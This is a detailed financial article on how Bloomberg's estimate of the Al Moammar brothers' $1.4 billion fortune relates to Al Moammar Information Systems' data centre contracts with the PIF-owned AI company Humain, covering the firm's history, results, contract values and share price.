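# The Al Moammar brothers' $1.4 billion fortune and the MIS data centre contract with Humain

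## What Bloomberg reported in August 2026

Al Moammar Information Systems Co. (MIS) is a technology company in Riyadh that builds and runs data centres. It is listed on the Saudi Exchange, and two brothers, Ibrahim and Khalid Al Moammar, own slightly more than half of its shares. The company's largest contract is with Humain, an artificial intelligence company owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

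On 26 August 2026 Bloomberg published *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom* (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026), a short story that Fortune magazine also carried. It put the brothers' combined fortune at about $1.4 billion, citing the Bloomberg Billionaires Index, the news agency's running estimate of very large private fortunes. The story attributed the fortune to a single asset, the brothers' stake of just over 50% in MIS.

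The value of that holding had risen with MIS shares, which were up 87% since the start of 2026 and reached a record high on the day of the story. The company's market value was now 9.75 billion riyals ($2.6 billion). The same day, MIS had announced that its data centre project for Humain would grow from 50 to 250 megawatts. El Chmouri and Sazonov valued the enlarged contract at more than 8.76 billion riyals ($2.34 billion), about seven times MIS's 2025 revenue. They also mentioned a separate deal that week, under which MIS would host Humain's computers in its data centres.

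Bloomberg presented the brothers as an example of private wealth made from state-backed investment in AI during a regional spending boom. The sovereign funds of Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates together oversee more than $4 trillion, and the Gulf states have kept building even though data centres have become targets in the US war with Iran.

The $1.4 billion that Bloomberg reported is the brothers' joint fortune. Divided in proportion to their stakes, it comes to roughly $780 million for Ibrahim and $620 million for Khalid, so neither would be a billionaire. The 87% rise in MIS's share price is for the year to date, not a response to one contract. On the day of the announcement, the shares rose as much as 5.2% and were up 2.4% by mid-session, according to *MIS Raises Humain Contract Above 8.8 Billion* (2026) in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. Bloomberg wrote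 that the brothers control MIS, but they are not its founders. The company's first registration, in 1979, carried the name of a Muhammad Al Moammar.

### The brothers, MIS and Humain

Khalid Al Moammar is the chairman of MIS and Ibrahim is the deputy chairman, though Ibrahim has the larger stake. Saudi Exchange's company profile, *Al Moammar Information Systems Co*, listed Ibrahim with 27.99% and Khalid with 22.12% in late April 2026. Together they held 50.11%, and selling about 35,000 of the company's 30 million shares would take them below half.

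Both are non-executive directors, so they sit on the board but leave daily management to the chief executive, Abdullah Al Ghamdi. The board reappointed the brothers to their posts in July 2025 for a term ending in July 2029, as the Saudi financial news site Argaam reported in *MIS reappoints Khalid Al Moammar as Chairman* (2025). Khalid earned a degree in industrial engineering in Seattle in 1980, and Ibrahim earned one in business administration at King Saud University in Riyadh in 1991. Both also sit on the boards of two mapping companies, Esri Saudi Arabia and Digital Maps.

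MIS began in information technology services and later moved into data centres. It became the first company in its sector to list on the Saudi Exchange when it offered 30% of its shares to the public in 2019, according to Saudipedia's *Al Moammar Information Systems Company* (2023). Its clients include the oil company Aramco, the telecoms group STC, Al Rajhi and various ministries. MIS was small relative to the Humain project, with a 2025 net profit of 96 million riyals on revenue of 1.27 billion riyals, a margin of about 7.6%.

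Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who also chairs the PIF, launched Humain, formally called Future Artificial Intelligence Co. A joint announcement with Amazon (2025) describes a business that covers data centres, cloud platforms and AI models, and Humain's plans include Arabic large language models. The data centres are the part that matters to MIS, which builds them for Humain.

The PIF has about $900 billion and invests across the Saudi economy, from technology companies to the very large construction schemes that Saudis call giga projects. It has lately tried to limit spending at the companies it owns, and Fortune (2026) reported that Humain was looking to outside investors for a $2.5 billion fund to help pay for the 250 megawatts. The state therefore backs Humain, the customer, while MIS is a private-sector contractor. When Humain awarded it the first large project, MIS declared that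 the deal involved no related parties, meaning people with an interest on both sides.

### Market value, riyals and megawatts

In late April 2026 an MIS share cost 174.80 riyals, which gave the company's 30 million shares a market capitalisation of 5.24 billion riyals. The 9.75 billion riyals in the Bloomberg story correspond to a share price of 325 riyals. Each one-riyal rise in the share price adds 30 million riyals to the company's value and about 15 million riyals ($4 million) to the brothers' joint holding. The value of their holding is on paper, based on the price of the small part of the shares that trades on a given day, and nobody has offered the brothers that sum for their half.

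El Chmouri and Sazonov noted that the contract was worth slightly less than MIS's market capitalisation. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the two amounts measure different things. Market capitalisation is what investors think the company is worth, based on the profits they expect. The contract's value is what Humain would pay if it ordered everything, and MIS has to cover equipment and construction from that money before it keeps anything.

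The contract value is also inexact, because MIS did not announce a sum in riyals. It told the exchange that the total exceeded 689% of its 2025 revenue of 1,272.4 million riyals, which works out to 8.77 billion. Bloomberg's "more than 8.76 billion" and Al-Eqtisadiah's 8.8 billion are both roundings of this figure. The percentage includes value-added tax, which a seller collects for the government and does not count as revenue, so the contract is worth somewhat less than seven years of sales at the 2025 level.

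Saudi Arabia has fixed its currency at 3.75 riyals to the dollar since 1986, as Argaam's *SAR-USD peg preserves domestic price stability* records, so 8.76 billion riyals is worth $2.34 billion. The peg was still in place in the summer of 2026, when the International Monetary Fund endorsed it in its yearly review of the Saudi economy, according to the Saudi Central Bank's *IMF Commends SAMA's Prudent Liquidity Management in the Article IV Consultation* (2026). The dollar value of the brothers' stake therefore moves with the share price and hardly at all with the exchange rate.

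The industry measures data centres in megawatts (MW), the electrical power that a site can supply, because power limits how many computers can run there. Some companies count only the power that reaches the computers and others add the cooling, so comparisons between projects are rough. In January 2022 MIS and the investment firm Saudi Fransi Capital announced six data centres across the kingdom with 24 MW in all, an average of 4 MW each, according to the market research firm DC Byte's *Al Moammar Information Systems*. Even on a rough comparison, the Humain project is more than ten times the size of the six together. The project's original size, 50 MW, is about what one large customer may want for itself. When Humain announced a further 84 MW of computing capacity in October 2026, 50 MW of it was for a single unnamed American client, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands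 Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

### Building a data centre and renting one out

The Bloomberg story mentions two types of work that MIS does for Humain. Under a design-and-build contract, MIS plans and constructs a data centre that then belongs to Humain. MIS earns money during construction and then needs a new order. The 250 MW project is a contract of this type. Its first stage, for 50 MW, was priced at about 1.88 billion riyals ($501 million) including tax, according to *MIS signs SAR 1.88 bn deal with HUMAIN* (Ismail, 2026).

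Colocation, or hosting, is closer to a lease. The customer brings its own computers and rents a place to run them. In a five-year agreement that MIS signed with Aramco in 2026, for example, the rent covers racks, cooling, power, connectivity and security, according to Telecompaper's *MIS wins Aramco contract to lease data centre infrastructure*. These contracts are usually smaller. Argaam's *MIS wins SAR 51.2M project with HUMAIN* (2025) reported that Humain awarded MIS a colocation project worth 51.2 million riyals in October 2025. That is less than a thirtieth of the price of the 50 MW building contract.

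The colocation deal in the Bloomberg story was probably a larger one. *Al Moammar Expands Its Projects with Humain* (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026) reports that Humain chose MIS in June 2026 for hosting services worth more than 30% of MIS's 2025 revenue, or over 381 million riyals, and that the two companies expected to sign by 22 September. This work is separate from the 8.76 billion riyals.

### From letter of award to work order

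Saudi listed companies must publish material news, so investors often hear about the same project several times as it becomes more certain. The customer first sends a letter of award, telling the company it has won the work. A signed contract follows, usually weeks or months later. Humain awarded MIS the 50 MW project on 23 December 2025, and the companies expected to sign on 15 February 2026 (Argaam, *MIS wins project with HUMAIN worth over 155% of 2024 revenues*, 2025). They signed on 4 March.

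The expansion was at the first of these steps when Bloomberg published. Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026) reports that MIS received a letter of award on 25 August for another 200 MW, to be built in phases, and announced it the next day. MIS expected to sign the final contract within two weeks, and in the meantime it planned to start on work that Humain had already approved. It did not say how long the new contract would run or when the expansion would show up in its accounts. The "contract" of 8.76 billion riyals therefore consisted, on that day, of a signed agreement for 50 MW and a promise of one for the other 200 MW.

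The companies signed on 19 September, a little later than planned. Al-Eqtisadiah set out the terms in *MIS Signs a 64.6 Million Riyal Contract with SDAIA* (2026), an article mainly about another customer, the Saudi data and AI authority. The new agreement replaced the one from March and covered the full 250 MW. Humain releases the 8.76 billion riyals of work in pieces, through work orders, and MIS committed to announcing each order as it arrived, along with its value, its duration and the period in which it would affect the accounts.

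The first work order came at the start of October. It was for 50 MW and worth more than 148% of MIS's 2025 revenue, according to *MIS Receives First Work Order from Humain* on the Saudi news site Akhbaar 24. That is about 1.88 billion riyals, the same as the price of the March contract. MIS dated the order's effect on its accounts to the second quarter of 2026, months before the expansion existed. The order moved the original project under the new agreement and added no new business.

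## MIS before its large Humain contract, 1979 to 2025

### The founders and the family's shares

Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS) began as Muhammad Al Moammar & Partners Co., which three partners registered in Riyadh on 15 November 1979. It traded as Computer Services Centre. According to the prospectus for MIS's 2019 listing, Muhammad Al Moammar and Abdullah Al Moayyed each held 45% of the capital of one million riyals, and Hamad Al Ajaji held the other 10%. Khalid and Ibrahim had no shares. Khalid was about 24 and had not yet finished his degree in Seattle, and Ibrahim was 11 or 12.

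Khalid became a shareholder in April 1983, when the two outside partners left. Al Moayyed transferred his whole stake to Khalid, and Al Ajaji split his between Khalid and Muhammad, so that each then owned half the company. Khalid had spent the previous two years as a project manager at the Saudi Industrial Development Fund, a state lender. He then became chief executive of the family company and kept the job until 2017.

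In July 1992, seven months after Ibrahim graduated, Muhammad and Khalid each transferred 333 of his 1,000 shares to him, so that the three held a third each. In the same resolution, they renamed the company Al Moammar Information Systems. Ibrahim was its executive vice-chairman from 1994 to 2017.

Muhammad was almost certainly their brother. All three men have the same father's name, and the family's inheritances are consistent with their being brothers. After Muhammad died in 2008, a sixth of his stake went to Latifa Al Moammar, which is the share Islamic law gives the mother of a man who leaves children. When her own shares passed to her heirs in 2017, Khalid and Ibrahim each received twice as much as each of five women, which is the ratio Islamic law sets between sons and daughters.

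Most of Muhammad's third stayed with his own side of the family. Khalid and Ibrahim gained only about 1.2 percentage points each, through Latifa's estate, so nearly all of what they owned before the listing came from the transfers of 1983 and 1992. In 2018 Ibrahim owned 34.56% and Khalid 31.56%. Ibrahim, the last to join, had more because Khalid had transferred about 3% of the company to seven relatives by 2008.

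The owners put very little money into the company. They increased its share capital from one million riyals in 1979 to 160 million in October 2018 by converting retained profits into new shares at each step.

### The 2019 listing

In March 2019 the family sold 4.8 million of MIS's 16 million shares to the public at 45 riyals each. The sale raised 216 million riyals, or about 201 million after costs, all of which went to the sellers rather than to the company. Khalid and Ibrahim owned about two thirds of the company and sold in proportion, so their part came to roughly 133 million riyals ($35 million).

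Most of the shares went to institutions. Individual investors could buy up to 480,000 shares in total, and 7,947 of them applied for 713,650, according to Argaam's *Al Moammar Information's retail offering 149% oversubscribed* (2019). Their demand was therefore about one and a half times the supply, less than the headline suggests. Trading began on 24 April.

The offer price valued MIS at 720 million riyals ($192 million), about 11 times its 2018 profit and less than a tenth of its market value in August 2026. The share prices are harder to compare because MIS has since given existing shareholders free bonus shares. The Capital Market Authority, the Saudi regulator, approved one bonus share for every four held, which raised the total from 16 million to 20 million. MIS now has 30 million shares.

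The listing also ended the two brothers' joint majority by reducing their combined stake from 66.1% to 46.3%. Another 19 relatives held 23.7%, which kept the family in control. The brothers now hold 50.11%, so this includes shares they have acquired since 2019. Nearly all of the increase is Ibrahim's.

### Selling and maintaining other companies' technology

When it listed, MIS bought hardware and software from foreign suppliers, adapted them to Saudi customers' needs, installed them and often maintained them. It had no products of its own. Oracle accounted for 30% of its cost of sales between 2015 and mid-2018, and Cisco for another 10%. Its work included hospital records, passport systems, digital maps for municipalities, office networks and protection against hackers.

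MIS had thin margins. In the first half of 2018 it kept 11.7% of its revenue as gross profit, which is what remains after the direct cost of the work but before overheads. The maintenance unit, which competed mainly on price, had a gross margin of only 7.4%. It employed 582 people on 19 projects, by far the most of any unit. When MIS won a maintenance contract, it hired the previous contractor's staff, and when it lost one, it dismissed its people or passed them to the next contractor. The best margin, 25.8%, came from a smaller unit that sold software and services for running IT departments.

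MIS sold mainly to the state. Ministries and other government bodies accounted for 59% of its sales in the first half of 2018, and state-linked companies for another 9%. But the orders were spread widely. Aramco, the largest customer, accounted for 5.7% of sales between 2015 and mid-2018, and the ten largest customers together for 37.6%. MIS had never depended on one buyer as heavily as the Humain project would later require. It knew that customers might pay late or not at all, and its prospectus warned investors about doubtful debts from large customers and government bodies.

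### Data centres, the fund and Edarat

Data centres were a small part of MIS's business in 2018. It fitted them out for customers as part of its systems and networking work, and the new business lines it was considering were digital services, smart cities and industrial security. Data centres became a bigger part of its plans in June 2021, when it signed a memorandum with Saudi Fransi Capital to set up a private fund that would develop and own them. Zawya (2021), a business news site, reported that the fund would start at about 700 million riyals and could grow to 3.5 billion.

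MIS and Saudi Fransi Capital signed the detailed agreements in July. Argaam's *MIS, Saudi Fransi Capital sign agreements to develop, design, manage data center* (2021) reports that the fund would own the six 4 MW centres, with a budget of 1.2 billion riyals, and MIS would design, build and manage them. MIS would earn 10% of the budget, about 120 million riyals, for development and design, paid partly in cash and partly in units of the fund. It would also receive 7% of the centres' revenue for managing them over at least 15 years. The units made MIS a part-owner of the centres, which gave it a financial interest in how well they let. The fund, Saudi Data Centers Fund 1, launched in October 2021 with a target size of 1.5 billion riyals, according to Argaam's *MIS receives notice from Saudi Fransi Capital* (2021).

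The effect on MIS's sales was large and uneven. Argaam's breakdown of revenue shows 141 million riyals from the data sector in 2022, 642 million in 2023 and 462 million in 2024. Quarterly revenue from the sector peaked at 252 million riyals in the first quarter of 2023 and had fallen to 61 million by the third quarter of 2025.

MIS's data sector brought in 44% of revenue in 2023 and 38% in 2024, when maintenance and networking together brought in more. The Bloomberg story carried by Fortune describes MIS as an IT services company that pivoted to data centres, which slightly overstates the change in the years before Humain.

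Construction also seems to have run late. MIS had expected to finish the six centres by the end of 2022, but in July 2025 Zawya described the fund's initial capacity, by then 32 MW, as still under development. Part of the original work was therefore more than two years late, unless all the unfinished capacity belonged to the 8 MW that the partners had added to the plan.

In the same month MIS and the fund reached a framework agreement to add up to 112 MW over 36 months. It set the terms but no price, and the fund would order capacity by sending notices. The first notice came in November 2025 and covered 72 MW, at an estimated value of about 3 billion riyals ($800 million), or 42 million riyals per megawatt. Zawya reported that MIS expected the first 24 MW to affect its accounts from the first quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027, and would give details of the other 48 MW within six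 months. The 2025 results include none of this work.

The fund was MIS's biggest data centre customer in this period. The state data and AI authority, SDAIA, also gave MIS a 36-month contract worth 228 million riyals to expand its Naqaa data centre in Riyadh, Zawya reported in 2025.

Edarat, a smaller technology company in Riyadh, has been MIS's partner in this field for longer than the fund has. MIS owned half of it, and three individual investors owned the rest. Khalid became Edarat's chairman in 2008, the year it was set up, and Ibrahim joined its board. MIS passed some of its projects to Edarat to install and manage. Edarat also provides infrastructure for hosting and cloud computing, according to Argaam's article *Edarat shares debut on Nomu today*. The company listed in December 2022 on Nomu, the Saudi Exchange's market for smaller companies.

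MIS's stake in Edarat was down to 40% by March 2024, when it sold another 10% of the company for 61.5 million riyals. Edarat wanted to move to the main market and needed the sale to qualify. (The 25% in the title of Argaam's *MIS sells 25% stake in Edarat in SAR 61.5M deal* (2024) is a quarter of MIS's own holding.) In October 2025 Edarat's board agreed to acquire 40% of National Excellence, a data centre company that MIS had owned outright, according to Argaam's *Edarat acquires 40% stake in MIS subsidiary* (2025).

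### Results from 2019 to 2025

The table shows Argaam's figures for MIS's results, in millions of riyals. Unusual items are gains and losses that Argaam separates from the ordinary business.

| Year | Revenue | Net profit | Unusual items | Net profit without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 998 | 76 | – | 76 |
| 2020 | 675 | 81 | – | 81 |
| 2021 | 639 | 56 | – | 56 |
| 2022 | 790 | 96 | 15 | 81 |
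| 2023 | 1,460 | 14 | −93 | 107 |
| 2024 | 1,213 | 122 | 73 | 49 |
| 2025 | 1,272 | 96 | 46 | 50 |

Revenue fell in 2020 at least partly because of a change in accounting. MIS had reported 782 million riyals for the first three quarters, more than the final figure for the whole year, and its gross profit rose. For some products that it resold, it probably began to count only its margin as revenue instead of the full price. Revenue before and after that year is therefore not comparable.

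In 2023 MIS's revenue almost doubled, but its profit fell almost to zero. It lost 69.4 million riyals in the third quarter. Argaam's *MIS earns SAR 26.7 mln in 9M 2023* (2023) attributes the loss to write-downs of contract assets (work done but not yet billed) and trade receivables (bills customers had not yet paid). The write-downs meant that MIS no longer expected to collect all the money for work it had done. Before them, it had operating income of 35 million riyals on revenue of 361 million for the quarter. It lost another 12.7 million in the fourth quarter, as its gross margin fell to 11%.

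Argaam counts 93 million riyals of the 2023 losses as unusual, which lifts that year's adjusted profit to 107 million, the highest in the table. This is generous to MIS, because unpaid bills may be a normal part of business for a contractor with large public clients. In 2025, MIS's provisions for customers who might not pay rose by another 60 million riyals, and Argaam treated these as an ordinary cost.

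The 2024 profit was the highest in the table, but well over half of it came from investments. The sale of Edarat shares alone produced a gain of 57.6 million riyals, because MIS carried those shares in its accounts at less than 4 million. In the first nine months of the year the Edarat sale and a higher valuation of MIS's data centre fund units together added 77 million, as Argaam reported at the time. For the full year, unusual items came to 73 million, or 60% of net profit. (Saudi Exchange's profile gives the 2024 profit as 124.4 million riyals where Argaam has 122 million, probably because MIS later revised the figure.)

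The share of the 2025 profit that came from investments is less certain. Argaam's table lists 46 million riyals of unusual items, about 48% of the profit, but has no entry for the fourth quarter. Its article on the same results mentions 78 million riyals of fair-value gains (increases in the value of MIS's investments), which would be 81%. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since MIS recorded an investment gain in the fourth quarter.

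That gain came from a small portfolio of AI companies. In January 2024 the board had set aside 40 million riyals for such investments, and during 2025 MIS sold three of them:

- In February it sold its stake in OpenAI for $8.4 million, having paid $5 million. The gain was 12.8 million riyals, according to Argaam's *MIS sells entire investment in OpenAI, achieves capital gain of SAR 12.8M* (2025).
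- In June it sold its stake in Anthropic for $9.3 million, having paid $5.1 million. Argaam's *MIS exits Anthropic investment, books SAR 16M gain* (2025) gives the gain as 16 million riyals.
- In December it sold its stake in xAI for $4.2 million, having paid $1 million. The gain was 12.2 million riyals, according to Argaam's *MIS exits xAI, records SAR 12.2M gain on stake sale*.

The three sales account for about 41 million of the 78 million riyals, and the fund units probably account for most of the rest. MIS's net profit in the fourth quarter was 4.8 million riyals, so it would have made a loss without the xAI sale.

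The ordinary business's gross profit rose from 164 million riyals in 2019 to 298 million in 2025, and its gross margin reached 23%. Little of this increase reached the shareholders, because other costs also grew. In 2025 administrative expenses rose by 28 million riyals, on top of the larger provisions. The chief executive, Abdullah Al Ghamdi, told Argaam in *MIS secures over SAR 3B in new contracts* (2025) that financing costs had risen by 23 million riyals in the first nine months and that subsidiaries had lost 12 million.

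### The position at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, MIS had liabilities of 2.64 billion riyals and equity (assets minus liabilities) of 346 million, according to its Saudi Exchange profile. Liabilities were 7.6 times equity, up from 5.5 times two years earlier. They include money owed to suppliers as well as bank debt. Argaam's valuation figures, published with the 2025 results, imply debt of about 1.19 billion riyals after subtracting cash.

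MIS made a profit in 2025 but paid out more than it earned, so its equity fell by about 75 million riyals. Its four dividends that year came to 5.60 riyals a share, or 168 million in total, and roughly half of that went to Ibrahim and Khalid. Much of the remaining equity consisted of data centre investments that were hard to turn into cash. MIS valued them at 198 million riyals at the end of September, about half of its equity at that point.

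MIS's operating cash flow was erratic. Operations used 89 million riyals in 2023 and 88 million in 2024. They used another 372 million in the first nine months of 2025, but brought in 613 million in the fourth quarter, which made the full year positive. A contractor that pays for equipment and labour before its customers pay must borrow to cover the gap, which grows with the size of the project.

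In November 2025 Al Ghamdi put MIS's backlog, the work it had won but not yet carried out, at nearly 9.4 billion riyals. That is more than the later value of the whole Humain contract, but he included work that was not yet firm. Signed contracts in the core business made up 3.5 billion. Another 750 million was for awards awaiting signature, and 1.5 billion was for framework agreements that customers had yet to turn into orders. He expected about 2.5 billion from data centre projects. These amounts add up to 8.25 billion, somewhat short of his total.

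In December Humain added its 50 MW project, at a price, including tax, of more than five times MIS's equity.

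## The first Humain contracts and the share price, October 2025 to August 2026

### Three orders in eight months

The 50 MW project was Humain's second order to MIS. The first, in October 2025, was a small order worth 51.2 million riyals to host a high-density AI cluster, a group of computers packed so closely that they need unusually strong power and cooling. Argaam reported that Humain chose MIS on 20 October and that MIS announced it a week later, when the letter of award arrived. The companies signed a 60-month contract about a month after that.

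This was worth roughly 10 million riyals a year, which made Humain a minor customer. The Saudi Central Bank agreed to pay MIS more than twice as much in total, 114 million riyals over three years, to renew software licences and support. MIS announced that contract on 24 December, the day after the 50 MW award, according to Arab News' *Saudi PIF-backed Humain awards AI data center project to MIS* (2025).

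The 50 MW award was worth more than 155% of MIS's 2024 revenue. The companies signed the 12-month contract on 4 March 2026, 17 days later than planned. This contract was for the project MIS had won in December, although Zawya described the December award at the time as "a similar project". Al-Eqtisadiah treats the award and the contract as the same project, and MIS valued both at the same percentage of its 2024 revenue.

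On 22 June 2026 Humain awarded MIS more hosting work, worth over 30% of MIS's 2025 revenue. The table compares the three orders. The last column excludes Saudi Arabia's 15% value-added tax and spreads each contract's value evenly over its term.

| Awarded | Work | Value with tax (million riyals) | Signed | Term | Revenue per year without tax (million riyals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | Hosting | 51 | Around late November 2025 | 5 years | 9 |
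| 23 December 2025 | Designing and building 50 MW | 1,880 | 4 March 2026 | 1 year | 1,635 |
| 22 June 2026 | Hosting | 382 | Probably August 2026 | 5 years | 66 |

The building contract would bring in more revenue in its single year than MIS's whole business did in 2025. The larger hosting contract would bring in about 5% of MIS's 2025 revenue each year for five years.

### The hosting contract signed in August

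The hosting deal in the Bloomberg story was very probably the contract for the June award. On 25 August, the financial news site Mubasher reported that the companies had signed a five-year contract, with the same customer and service as the June award (*Al Moammar Signs Data Centre Hosting Contract with Humain for 5 Years*). The deal cannot be the October 2025 award, because the companies had signed that contract the year before, and Al-Eqtisadiah listed no other hosting award from Humain when it reviewed the orders in June.

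The timing is slightly odd because MIS had expected to sign on 22 September, so the contract came four weeks early, whereas the 50 MW contract had come late. Humain could also have made another award in July or August. But if the August contract was for the work awarded in June, it brought MIS no new business that week, and investors had known its approximate value for two months.

### Working out a price from a percentage

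The price of the 50 MW project, like that of the later expansion, has to be worked out from MIS's revenue. MIS said the project was worth more than 155% of its revenue of 1,213 million riyals, which puts the price above 1,880 million. In October 2026 MIS valued the same work at more than 148% of its 2025 revenue, or at least 1,883 million riyals, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Al-Moammar Receives First Work Order Under HUMAIN Agreement* (2026). If the price had not changed and MIS rounded down to a whole percentage both times, the project cost between 1,883 and 1,892 million riyals.

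This comes to just under 38 million riyals ($10 million) per megawatt, or about 33 million without tax. The data centre fund's November 2025 order, for 72 MW, works out at 42 million per megawatt, and the budget for its original six centres at 50 million. Humain therefore seems to have paid less per megawatt than the fund, even though the fund's November order was larger. The comparison is rough, since the fund's figures may cover different items and may not include tax.

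### Results for the first half of 2026

MIS published its half-year results in the last week of July. Revenue rose 28%, from 709 million to 910 million riyals. That was the fastest growth among listed Saudi application and technology services companies, according to Ajel News' *Saudi tech firms post SAR 12.99bn in H1 revenue* (2026). Net profit fell 16%, from 66.1 million to 55.7 million riyals, as Argaam's *46 firms disclosed Q2 2026 results* (2026) shows.

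The fall in profit is probably misleading. MIS's profit for the first half of 2025 included a gain of about 29 million riyals from selling its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and would otherwise have been about 37 million. Unless MIS had similarly large investment gains in 2026, its ordinary business earned more than a year earlier.

Revenue grew less than investors might have expected from the new projects. MIS had said that the Humain project would affect its accounts from the second quarter, and it expected the fund's first 24 MW to do so from the first. Spread evenly over four quarters, the Humain project would bring in about 410 million riyals a quarter and the fund's 24 MW about 200 million. At those rates, the two would have produced about 800 million riyals in the half-year, almost as much as MIS's total revenue. The rest of its business cannot have shrunk that far, so most of the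 construction revenue was still to come. The early months of such a project go largely into design and ordering equipment, so a slow start would not be surprising.

Management said on its results call that the strong second quarter was not the peak. It stood by its targets and expected data centre projects to keep the company growing, according to Argaam's *Al Moammar: Management Expects Growth Momentum to Continue*.

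### When the shares rose

The share price did not follow the sizes of the contracts. The table sets it beside the news.

| Date | Share price (riyals) | Change since previous date | MIS news in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | 157.50 | | |
| Start of 2026 | about 174 | +10% | 50 MW award |
| 29 April 2026 | 176.90 | +2% | 50 MW contract signed; 2025 results |
| 22–23 June 2026 | 218.20 | +23% | June hosting award |
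| 24 August 2026 | about 304 | +39% | Half-year results; Aramco agreement |
| 26 August 2026 | 325 | +7% | August hosting contract; expansion to 250 MW |

The prices for 3 December and 29 April come from the data site Stock Analysis, and the June price is from Mubasher's *MIS, HUMAIN collaborate to boost Saudi tech sector* (2026). Two other prices are calculated from reported gains. An 87% rise to 325 riyals implies a starting price of about 174. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the shares rose 5.7% on 25 August to 321.40 riyals, which implies a price of about 304 the previous day.

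By late April, MIS had signed a contract worth one and a half times its annual revenue, but its shares had gained only 2% since the start of the year. Any of three things could have held them back. Investors had known about the project since December, so the signing only removed some doubt. MIS had also reported a 21% fall in profit for 2025. The war had begun in late February, days before the signing, and according to the accounting firm PwC (2026), it pushed the oil price from about $72 to nearly $120 a barrel at its peak and made investors in the region reassess risk.

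Almost all of the year's rise came after April. More than half of it, about 86 of 151 riyals, came between the June award and 24 August, before MIS announced the expansion.

### What could have moved them

Only the June award has a reported link to the share price. On 23 June, the day after the award, the shares reached a 52-week high, which Mubasher's *MIS Share Hits 52-Week High* attributed to the award. That is a journalist's explanation, but it is plausible for one day's trading.

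The hosting contract is too small to explain the whole rise in MIS's market value since April. Between 29 April and 22–23 June, that value grew by about 1.2 billion riyals, more than three times what Humain would pay under the contract over five years, before deducting MIS's costs.

Over the next two months, the market value grew by another 2.6 billion riyals. MIS published its half-year results in this period, and investors may have given more weight to the revenue growth and management's confidence than to the lower profit. By 7 August, MIS had also announced its leasing agreement with Aramco, which runs for five years with an option for two more but has no fixed value. Telecompaper reported that Aramco will place individual purchase orders at agreed prices, so investors could not know how much revenue the agreement would bring. Only the timing links the results and the Aramco agreement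 to the rise in the shares.

Analysts' reports, changes to the stock indices that funds track and the wider Saudi market could also have affected the share price. Better profits across the sector are a weak explanation, since the combined profit of its companies, including MIS, rose by less than 5% in the first half.

MIS's own profits do not explain the rise either. At the start of the year its market value was about 54 times its 2025 profit. On 24 August it was about 107 times its profit for the 12 months to June, so investors must have expected profits to grow a great deal.

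Investors probably expected more data centre orders, and Humain was an obvious source. Humain had planned to get much of its capacity from a joint venture with STC, which was to start with 250 MW and could grow to 1,000 MW. But in June 2026 STC extended the preliminary agreement by six months, citing the project's size and unfinished regulatory and operational steps, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. Some investors may have guessed that Humain would give MIS more work during the delay, though here too the only evidence is the timing.

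## The expansion to 250 megawatts and the calculation of the fortune

### The letter of award

Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the letter of award MIS received from Humain on 25 August 2026 covered additional data centres, so 250 MW is the total for several facilities. The first 50 MW would continue on its existing schedule.

The project is very large for Saudi Arabia. MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal* cites a forecast by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal that the kingdom's installed data centre capacity will grow from 410 MW to 1,000 MW by 2030. If the project's 250 MW is measured in the same way, it equals about three fifths of existing capacity and more than 40% of the forecast growth.

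MIS did not say how long the new work would take. If it built the other 200 MW in 12 months, the term of the March contract, the work would add about 6 billion riyals to that year's revenue, nearly five times the company's total revenue in 2025. If the work were spread over four years, it would add about 1.5 billion riyals a year.

MIS also gave no price in riyals, although it often publishes exact sums. In April 2026 it announced a purchase order from the Ministry of Education worth 114,553,137.60 riyals, according to Saudi Exchange. For the larger Humain awards, it has said only that the price exceeds a certain percentage of its own revenue. Humain may not want other contractors to know what it pays, but neither company has given that as the reason.

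On the Wednesday MIS announced 6.9 billion riyals of new work, its shares touched 338 riyals, their highest price since the company listed, and then lost most of the gain. At 325 riyals, the price used to calculate the market value in the Bloomberg story, MIS's value had risen only about 1%, or 108 million riyals, that day.

This may be partly because investors had bought in advance. Including Tuesday's rise, MIS's value grew by about 630 million riyals over two days, still less than a tenth of the price of the new work. That is not surprising for a contractor that spends most of what it receives on equipment and construction.

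### Taking the tax out of the 689%

The 689% overstates the size of the project relative to MIS's sales, because Humain's price includes 15% value-added tax and MIS's revenue does not.

Press accounts of the August announcement give the 689% without mentioning tax, but there are two good reasons to think the figure includes it. The first is that MIS usually includes tax when it values its contracts. It did so for the 50 MW award in December 2025, according to Argaam, for the June 2026 hosting award, according to Mubasher, and in October for the first work order under the new agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

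The other reason is that the orders add up to 689% only if that figure includes tax. The first order, for 50 MW, was worth more than 148% of 2025 revenue with tax. Two further orders in October were worth more than 135% each, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. If all four additional 50 MW stages were worth 135% each, the five stages would total 688%, and rounding explains the missing point. If the 689% excluded tax, the first order would account for 129 points, and the other four would have to average 140% before tax or 161% after it. Neither figure matches the 135% that MIS announced.

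The table shows how much the tax changes.

| | With tax | Without tax |
|---|---|---|
| Whole project, 250 MW | 8.77 billion riyals | 7.62 billion riyals |
| In dollars | $2.34 billion | $2.03 billion |
| Compared with 2025 revenue | 689% | 599% |
| Compared with MIS's market value on 26 August | 90% | 78% |
| Price per MW, first 50 MW | 37.7 million riyals | 32.7 million riyals |
| Price per MW, additional 200 MW | 34.4 million riyals | 29.9 million riyals |

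The contract is therefore worth six years of MIS's sales at the 2025 level, rather than the roughly seven that El Chmouri and Sazonov reported. Their comparison of the contract with MIS's market value also changes, because the part MIS can count as revenue is more than a fifth smaller than that value.

The additional capacity is about 9% cheaper per megawatt than the first 50 MW. A discount for a larger order would explain this, as would reusing a design MIS had already drawn up. The difference is small enough that a change in what MIS supplies could also explain it.

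### How the brothers came to own half

On 23 April 2026, Ibrahim owned 8,398,300 of MIS's 30 million shares and Khalid owned 6,636,024, based on the percentages that Saudi Exchange publishes for directors. The exchange relies on the company for these figures. It updates them each trading day and shows any change from the day before, so a purchase or sale by either brother becomes public quickly.

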